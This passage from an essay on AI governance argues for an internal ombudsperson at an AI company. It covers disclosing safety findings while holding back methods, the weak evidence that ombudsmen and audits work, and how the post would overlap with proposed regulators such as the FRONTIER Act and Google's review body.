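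The ombudsperson can usually leave out dangerous details by publishing the result without the method. In the invented example, readers need the failure rate and the limit, but not the prompts. Before a launch, the failure rate is of little use to criminals because they cannot yet use the model. After a launch, it might encourage them to keep trying, so the reviewer could hold it back for a few weeks while the company repairs the safeguard. Cases are harder when the existence of a dangerous ability must itself be kept secret. The public might then get only a dated notice that a finding exists, while the directors and the outside body get the full text.

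### Weak evidence and overlap with regulators

Researchers have struggled to measure the benefits of ombudsmen, so an employer could reasonably ask why it should copy the role. Even among sympathetic Portuguese journalists, only 7 per cent credited the ombudsman with concrete changes. Research on auditing is a little more encouraging: Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, a problem that also undermines comparisons between newspapers.

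The case for the post should therefore rest on disclosure rather than a promise of fewer accidents, because cases such as NPR's foster-care report are better evidence for disclosure. The company could also make the post easier to evaluate than its newspaper counterparts were. Each year the ombudsperson would publish the number of notices received, findings made and recommendations accepted, along with how long the directors took to reply. After three years an outside auditor could re-examine a random sample of cases, including those in which the ombudsperson found nothing wrong. If the auditor kept finding problems that the ombudsperson had missed, the company should redesign the post or drop it.

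Others will say this is the government's job. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would license independent organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Google has proposed a review body to which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the proposal leaves open who would pay for the body, whether it would have guaranteed access to models, and how secret its findings would be. OpenAI also wants Congress to set common rules for testing, independent assessment and incident reporting.

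All of these would be more powerful than an ombudsperson, and a company should not use having an ombudsperson as an argument against them. Too many overlapping checks can also do harm. Schuett describes directors suffering from "assurance fatigue" when several reviewers report separately, and Schuett and colleagues fear that a company's own teams will assess risks less thoroughly if they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. The ombudsperson should accept other reviewers' sound test results instead of repeating the work.

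A regulator that examines a model for 30 days might not hear that the head of safety had resigned a month earlier, or that managers had just loosened a limit. An ombudsperson would know, and could tell the regulator the same day. If Congress gave inspectors permanent access to developers' staff and records, and required the inspectors to publish their findings, most of the reasons for a company to pay its own critic would disappear.
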